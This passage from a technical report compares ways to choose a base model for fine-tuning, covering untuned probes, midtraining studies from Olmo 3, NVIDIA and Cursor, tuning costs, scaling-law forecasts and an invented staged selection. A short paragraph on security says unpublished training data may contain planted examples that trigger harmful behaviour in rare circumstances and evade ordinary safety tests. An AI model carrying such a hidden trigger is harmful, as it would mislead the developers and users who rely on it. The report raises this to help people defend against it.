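which has a standard error of about 1/√(*n* − 3) for *n* models. A correlation of 0.90 gives *z* = 1.47, and with ten models the standard error is 0.38. The 95% interval for *z* therefore runs from 0.73 to 2.21, which corresponds to correlations from 0.62 to 0.98. The formula is only approximate for rank correlations, but it gives a fair idea of the uncertainty:

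| Measurement | Rank correlation | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per byte at the decisive step | 0.96 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| RepoBench | 0.83 | 0.42 to 0.96 |
| HumanEval | −0.39 | −0.82 to 0.31 |

The interval for HumanEval's correlation includes zero, so there is no good evidence that models with higher HumanEval scores make worse agents. HumanEval scores were probably uninformative for these ten models.

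The calculation treats the models as independent, but models from one developer share data and methods, so the real uncertainty is greater. Three of the ten are Nemotron models and two are from DeepSeek. Of RuDE's 16 models, 13 belong to the Qwen, Gemma and GLM families. The NVIDIA team also tried several sources of problems, scoring rules and values of *K* on the same ten models, and the best of many results usually looks better than it would on new models.

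A wide range of ability among the models compared also inflates correlations. Luan and colleagues measured this effect most directly, although they were testing a prompt and not a probe of potential. They compared scores before and after tuning on six tests, mostly of mathematics. The average Kendall's tau was 0.78 across six released Llama models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, but 0.26 across 16 checkpoints of their own small models, all tuned with the same SFT data. Assuming no ties, the untuned scores ranked 89% of pairs in the same order as the tuned scores in the first group, and only 63% in the second. The earlier study of 50 variants of one model also found most probes unreliable.

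The coding probes show the same weakness on a smaller scale. With 32 attempts on DeepSWE problems, the continuation probe ordered two of 45 pairs of models wrongly and tied two others. In both errors, it ranked another model above Kimi K2, whose tuned version scored less than three points higher than the other model's. With 500 problems, the standard error of a score near 70% is about two points, so the true order of the tuned versions is also uncertain. The probe separated strong models from weak ones well, but these data can't show whether it can rank models of nearly equal quality.

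Differences between developers' recipes could weaken or inflate the correlations. They add noise, which would hide some of a probe's value. But a company with more money and expertise may be better at both pre-training and post-training. Its base model would then score well on a probe and its tuned model would score well on tests, even if the base model contributed little to the tuned model's performance. Only experiments that use the same recipe for every model can rule this out, and each of the two probes has been tested in one such experiment, with three models.

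### Would model size predict as well?

Ranking models by parameter count requires no testing, so a probe should at least predict tuned performance better than that ranking does. Neither RuDE nor the NVIDIA paper reports this comparison.

Across the 16 models, total parameter count and average RuDE score have a rank correlation of 0.92, so choosing the larger model would usually lead to the same decision as choosing the one with the higher score. The probe is most useful where size and score disagree. For example, it ranks Seed OSS 36B above Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM 4.5 Air, and Qwen 3 4B above Qwen 2.5 7B. The reinforcement-learning experiment tested the last pair and confirmed RuDE's ranking. Several more tests of this kind would be more informative than a higher correlation across all 16 models.

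Five of the ten models in the coding study have a total size stated in that study or in *APTBench*:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Patch MCQ before tuning (%) | SWE-bench Verified after tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 26 | 34.8 | 52.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 | 38.8 | 69.2 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 106 | 35.6 | 57.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 | 46.1 | 70.7 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 40.5 | 71.3 |

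Size and Patch MCQ both have a rank correlation of 0.9 with the tuned scores because each gets one pair wrong, but size makes the more serious mistake. It ranks GLM 4.5 Air above Qwen 3.5 35B, and a developer who chose between them on that basis would lose nearly 12 points. Patch MCQ ranks Nemotron 3 Ultra above Kimi K2, where the wrong choice would lower the tuned score by less than one point. Five models are far too few to show that Patch MCQ is better in general, but the example shows why a study should report how much performance a developer would lose from its probe's mistakes as well as the correlation.

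Release date is another predictor available without running a probe. Qwen 3 4B is newer than Qwen 2.5 7B, and Qwen 3.5 35B is newer than GLM 4.5 Air, so a developer might have made the same choices from size and date alone.

### What the probes measure about safety

RuDE is the only one of these probes that covers safety. Its criteria fall into four groups, one of which, compliance, combines safety with usefulness and keeping to a persona. The 16 models averaged 52.0% on compliance, compared with 49.3% to 49.9% on the other three groups. Li and colleagues call compliance the strongest group for most models, but its average is only two percentage points above what guessing between two answers would give.

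They also didn't compare these scores with tests of refusal or over-refusal after tuning. Many of the safety criteria come from medical conversations, where the safer answer might include a warning or a question about the patient. A base model that picks such answers may well become a more careful medical assistant, but this is weak evidence of whether it will refuse to help with a crime. Li and colleagues acknowledge more generally that a model may recognise a good answer without being able to write one.

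The coding probes measure only whether a change passes the tests. A base model that does well on them would probably make a more capable agent for both harmful and harmless tasks.

A base model that looks safer than another may not remain safer after tuning. In the experiment with 4chan posts, the model that produced more toxic text before tuning produced less of it afterwards.

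## Records of how developers choose a base model

Developers rarely explain in detail why they picked one base model over another. Three of the fuller accounts come from the Allen Institute and NVIDIA, which chose among versions of their own models, and from Cursor, an AI coding tools company that built on another developer's model.

### Choosing among versions of one's own model

To choose midtraining data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues first tested individual sources in short runs, typically on 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion of web text. For mathematics alone, they tried 25 sources in 80 runs and kept five. They then combined promising sources into mixes of 100 billion tokens, trained a model on each mix, and tested it both untuned and after a quick round of SFT. They went through five rounds and published results for three:

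| Midtraining mix | Average before tuning | Average after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 37.3 |

The two columns come from different tests, so scores can be compared only within a column. Both columns rank the mixes in the same order, but the improvement from round 1 to round 3 was 1.0 point before tuning and only 0.1 after it. The team ran its new search for leaked test questions only on the round 5 data, so that round's real gain is probably larger than the table shows.

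Untuned scores mattered more in the choice of the final 32B checkpoint. The team averaged the weights of two midtraining runs and kept the merged model. All the improvements they cite for this decision are in untuned scores, such as math gains of 2.9 and 1.6 points over the separate runs.

Another of their experiments shows that such scores can mislead. When the midtraining data included a chat template's special markers, the GSM8K score fell from 49% to zero, mostly because the model began printing the markers and the grading software could not find its answers. A model needs to learn those markers in SFT anyway, so the zero was poor evidence of how well the model would do after tuning. The team still left the markers out because they did not want the base model to print them.

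NVIDIA relied more heavily on tuning. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, developed a midtraining recipe for coding agents. About three quarters of the data was new material, mostly code repositories, proposed code changes and records of agents at work, and the rest came mainly from earlier training. They gave each midtrained model and its starting checkpoint identical SFT, using either 33 billion tokens (short) or 100 billion (full). These are the results for Nemotron 3.5 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, with no midtraining and with 280 billion tokens of it:

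| Test | Short SFT: none | Short SFT: midtrained | Full SFT: none | Full SFT: midtrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.9 | 74.3 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.9 | 67.4 | 69.0 | 67.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 52.1 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE | 6.4 | 12.4 | 11.7 | 15.7 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 64.2 | 67.2 | 61.8 | 64.8 |

The midtrained model led on all five tests after short SFT but on only three after full SFT. The team also compared short and full SFT on an earlier version of a smaller model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Counting each pair of models on each test in both experiments, short SFT matched the order after full SFT for 10 of the 12 pairs that ended more than two points apart. It did so for only 5 of the 11 closer pairs, which is no better than guessing. Each comparison was a single run, and Singhal and colleagues warn that differences of one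 or two points may be noise.

They had also tried measurements on the untuned models that needed less compute, including bits per byte at the decisive step of a coding task. That probe had done very well across ten developers' models, but it did not track the tuned results closely enough to choose between versions of one model. In another probe, LoCoDiff, a model must reconstruct a file after a long series of edits. Ten billion tokens of midtraining, half of it edit histories, raised the share of perfect reconstructions to 29.8%, compared with 26.8% after 500 billion tokens of the full mix. A developer can therefore raise this score by training on the skill it tests, without necessarily making the model a better starting point for an agent.

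The measured benefit of midtraining also depended on the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and runs its commands. After short SFT, 65 billion tokens of midtraining raised Nemotron 3.5 Super's score on SWE-bench Verified by 0.6 points in the team's usual harness and by an average of 8.6 points in five others. Testing only in the usual harness would have missed most of the improvement.

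Midtraining Lightning at a high learning rate lowered its untuned MATH-500 score from 79.7 to 61.7, but the team chose that rate because it favoured coding-agent skills. Their SFT data also focused on agents, so the results do not show which version would make the best general assistant.

### Choosing another developer's model

Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Before training, Cursor compared Kimi K2.5 with other open models, including GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2, on three private tests (Chan, Shalaby and colleagues, 2026, *Composer 2 Technical Report*).

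The questions in the knowledge test come from occasions when an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web. In the tracking test, the model must reproduce the contents of a file after many edits, and the score is how many characters are wrong. The third measurement is the total negative log-likelihood of Cursor's own code, which should not be in any outside model's training data.

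| Candidate | Coding knowledge (%) | Tracking error (lower is better) | Negative log-likelihood, millions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.8 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.8 |

DeepSeek had the best score on two of the three tests. The last column gives each model's total over the same files, so DeepSeek's bits per byte were about 15% lower than Kimi's. Cursor still chose Kimi, citing strong general performance and "its efficiency in our infrastructure". The team did not publish how much weight it gave to each factor.

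The tracking test may deserve little weight, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 92.5% on coding knowledge but had a tracking error of 103, worse than all three candidates. The low likelihood of Cursor's code under Kimi deserves more weight, because Chan and colleagues also argue that a lower loss leads to better results from reinforcement learning. They trained three versions of a smaller Qwen model on different amounts of extra code, then applied the same SFT and reinforcement learning to each. Versions with a lower loss after SFT earned higher rewards. But with only three versions, each trained longer than the last, almost any measure that improves with training would have ranked them in the same order. All three also came from the same Qwen model, so the experiment does not show that loss can rank models from different developers.

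Cursor deliberately ignored the candidates' scores on agent benchmarks, which Chan and colleagues had found less predictive of final performance because reinforcement learning can change agent skills drastically. NVIDIA also considers agent benchmarks unreliable before post-training, but it responded by tuning its candidates before testing them. Cursor replaced agent benchmarks with measurements similar to those Singhal and colleagues found unreliable. The two positions don't directly contradict each other, since NVIDIA was comparing versions of its own models and Cursor was comparing models from three companies, but the teams drew different conclusions about whether untuned scores are good enough to act on.

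### What these accounts can prove

Composer 2 scored 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, and Chan and colleagues describe its performance as comparable to the best models. Kimi K2.5 was therefore a good enough starting point for Cursor's training, but this result does not show that it was a better one than DeepSeek V3.2 or GLM-5. Cursor chose it before training and did not report how the other two would have done with the same training.

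Most developers who choose an outside model don't tune the candidates they reject. Doing so would cost nearly as much as tuning the winner, and a company with a working product has little reason to pay for it. Successful products are also more likely to get a technical report, so published accounts probably underrepresent bad choices. A developer's explanation is still good evidence of which tests the team ran and which it considered worth reporting.

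The Olmo 3 and NVIDIA accounts are stronger evidence because both teams tuned the alternatives. But those alternatives shared an architecture and most of their pre-training. The results therefore support using short SFT to compare midtraining mixes, but are weaker evidence of how well it would compare models built by different companies.

### Reasons that scores leave out

A licence can rule out a model even if the model scores well. Willison (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership". A developer without such an agreement would have to check whether the public licence allows its intended use.

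Licences can also affect how a team builds its own base model. Ettinger and colleagues found that the SwallowCode dataset raised HumanEval scores by 10.3 points in a short midtraining run. They instead built and used their own version, which had a more permissive licence but raised the score by only 5.0 points with the same amount of data.

The cost of serving a model depends on both its total number of parameters and the number it uses for each token. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, so it does about as much arithmetic per token as Olmo 3 32B, which uses all of its parameters. But all of Kimi's weights must be in memory. At one byte per parameter, they fill thirteen 80-gigabyte GPUs, while Olmo's fit on one. This difference may matter little to a service with many users, because the same GPUs can handle many requests at once, but it may decide the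 choice for a hospital that wants to run an assistant on its own computers.

The evaluation suites for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Think contain no tests in languages other than English, so a team building an assistant for Turkish speakers would have to add its own. The team should also count how many tokens each candidate's tokenizer needs for ordinary Turkish text. If one needs twice as many as another, its answers will take about twice as many steps to generate and fill the context window twice as fast.

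Security concerns are harder to test. Most developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data, so others cannot inspect it for examples planted to produce harmful behaviour in rare circumstances. Ordinary safety tests would probably miss this behaviour because they would not include the trigger. Some customers may also refuse a model from a particular country, however well it performs.

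A developer's options can also change quickly. In August 2026, five months after the Composer 2 report, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had acquired it. Cursor said access to SpaceX's GPUs would help build stronger models and gave Grok 4.6 as an early example of the companies' joint work. A company with that much computing power has less need to start from someone else's model.

### The cost of tuning every candidate

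The most direct way to compare candidates is to tune them all, and Olmo 3 gives an idea of the price. For the 32B model, Ettinger and colleagues tried four SFT learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours:

4 × 256 × 36 = 36,864 GPU-hours

At the $2 per GPU-hour they use for the whole project, this costs about $74,000. Doing the same for ten candidates of this size would take 368,640 GPU-hours, cost about $737,000, and occupy the team's entire cluster of 1,024 GPUs for 15 days.

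This covers SFT alone. Testing, merging and confirming the SFT checkpoints took about another 12 hours. Running DPO at a set of learning rates, with 64 GPUs for each, took about 18 hours of compute time, but unstable hardware stretched the work over several days. The final reinforcement-learning runs took about five days. Reserving the whole cluster for all nine days of post-training would cost about $442,000 per candidate.

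Trying one learning rate instead of four would cut the compute for SFT by three quarters, but it could favour whichever candidate happened to suit that rate.

### Forecasting the result of a longer run

A developer can also tune each candidate on a small part of the data and estimate where it would end up with all of it. Lin, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law*, proposed an early method for this. Scaling laws for pre-training usually describe loss as a power of the amount of data, which gives a nearly straight line when both are on logarithmic scales. In fine-tuning, the researchers found that loss often falls slowly at first and reaches the straight part only later. They added a term for what the model had already learned in pre-training:

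*L*(*D*) = *B* / (*D*ₗ + *D*^β) + *E*

Here *L* is the loss on held-out examples and *D* is the number of tuning examples. *D*ₗ measures relevant knowledge from pre-training as an equivalent amount of tuning data. The exponent β describes how quickly the model learns from new examples, *B* scales the loss that training can remove, and *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited data. When *D*^β is much smaller than *D*ₗ, extra examples hardly change the loss.

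Two invented models, Aspen and Larch, both have β = 0.5 and *E* = 1. Aspen has *B* = 200 and *D*ₗ = 100, and Larch has *B* = 600 and *D*ₗ = 400.

| Tuning examples | Aspen's loss | Larch's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.50 |
| 400 | 2.67 | 2.43 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.18 | 1.43 |

Larch's and Aspen's losses cross, as the scores of Maple and Willow did in the earlier example. Larch still has the lower loss after 400 examples, but Aspen's is already falling faster.

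Lin and colleagues' selection method is designed to find the straight part of each model's curve. It tunes the model on the largest subset the developer's compute budget allows, then on half of that, a quarter and so on, and fits a straight line to the logarithms of loss and data size. When a new point falls too far from the line, the method treats that subset as part of the slow early phase, stops, and extends the line to the full dataset. Because each run is half as large as the one before, all the runs together take less than twice the compute of the largest.

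The researchers tested the method on 30 models with 100 million to 7 billion parameters. These are the results for FLAN, an instruction-tuning dataset, when the largest subset was an eighth or a 512th of the data. The last two columns give the chosen model's quality on a scale from 0% (the worst candidate) to 100% (the best).

| Selection method | Correlation, 1/8 of data | Correlation, 1/512 | Quality of choice, 1/8 | Quality of choice, 1/512 |
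|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the line | 0.91 | 0.46 | 94% | 93% |
| Loss after tuning on the subset | 0.61 | 0.16 | 93% | 60% |
| Performance before tuning | −0.11 | −0.11 | 85% | 85% |
| Number of parameters | −0.21 | −0.21 | 60% | 60% |

With an eighth of the data, forecasting gave a much higher correlation than picking the model that was ahead, but its choices were about as good. Forecasting chose better with smaller subsets. Some luck was involved even there, since its choice scored 85% with a 128th of the data and 93% with the smaller 512th.

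The method predicts loss, which may not correlate with chat quality or refusal behavior. Lin and colleagues also average the loss per token, so losses are not strictly comparable between models with different tokenizers. They did not test preference tuning or any model above 7 billion parameters. Their candidates included models such as GPT-2 and T5, which few developers would consider now.

*TuneAhead*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes a method for forecasting test scores instead of loss. A predictor combines facts about the dataset, such as its size, diversity and repetition, with measurements from a short trial run, such as how stable the loss is. On 370 held-out runs, its typical error was 1.47 points, and 95.1% of forecasts were within three points of the actual score.

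But all of the more than 1,300 runs started from the same model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so the results show that the method can screen datasets and training settings, but not whether it can choose between base models. Its limited accuracy would also make it less useful for comparing close candidates. If forecast errors were independent and normally distributed, two runs with forecasts two points apart would finish in the opposite order about one time in six.

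### A staged choice among ten candidates

A developer can combine these methods by using measurements that take little compute to remove weak candidates and saving those that take more for the rest. Suppose a team has ten candidates, A to J, each with about 32 billion parameters. The team first checked its requirements for licence, language, memory and security, because these checks need no training, and all ten candidates met them.

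The team runs a set of probes on all ten base models and keeps the best five. It runs short SFT on those five, using a third of the data and two learning rates, and keeps the best three. It tests those three for chat quality and safety. Finally, it runs full SFT on two of them at four learning rates.

| Candidate | Probe score | Average after short SFT | Chat win rate (%) | Harmful requests answered after later harmless training (%) | Average after full SFT |
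|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 58.0 | – | – | – |
| B | 69 | 61.5 | 52 | 4 | 66.0 |
| C | 68 | 60.8 | 49 | 6 | 66.9 |
| D | 66 | 57.1 | – | – | – |
| E | 64 | 61.0 | 51 | 31 | – |
| F | 63 | – | – | – | – |
| G to J | 47 to 60 | – | – | – | – |

The probes ranked A first, but A scored nearly three points below C after short SFT. Judging by NVIDIA's results, that gap is large enough to act on. E and F differed by only one point on the probes, so F may have been the better candidate.

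The chat win rates are too close to separate B, C and E. Refusal rates just after SFT would also be a poor reason to drop a base model, because different tuning data could change them. The team therefore fine-tunes each model briefly on harmless mathematics problems and checks whether it still refuses harmful requests. After this training, E answers 31% of the harmful requests, so the team drops it. This test should count for less if the team does not plan any further fine-tuning and will not let customers do any.

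The costs below use the Olmo 3 figures for SFT and invented figures for everything else. The last column is the assumed chance that the best candidate passes each stage it reaches.

| Stage | Candidates | GPU-hours | Chance of keeping the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10 | 100 | 85% |
| Short SFT | 5 | 30,720 | 90% |
| Chat and safety tests | 3 | 1,500 | 95% |
| Full SFT | 2 | 73,728 | 76% |

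The total is 106,048 GPU-hours, 29% of what full SFT would take for all ten. The best candidate has a 73% chance of reaching the last stage (0.85 × 0.90 × 0.95). Its chance of being chosen there is 76%, assuming that the finalists really differ by one point and that each score has a standard error of one point. The overall chance of choosing the best model is then about 55%.

Many of these mistakes would do little harm, because the chosen model would be nearly as good. For example, C's lead of 0.9 points over B is weak evidence, so the team could reasonably choose B if it were much cheaper to serve. Tuning all ten candidates fully would remove the risk of dropping the best one early, but it would not make the final scores more precise.

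The team could reduce its largest early risk by giving F short SFT too, which would take another 6,144 GPU-hours, only about 6% of the budget. It could also give the same training to one of G to J, chosen at random. A weak candidate that passes the probes will probably fail later, but the team will discover that it wrongly rejected a strong one only if it sometimes tunes a model that the probes ranked low.
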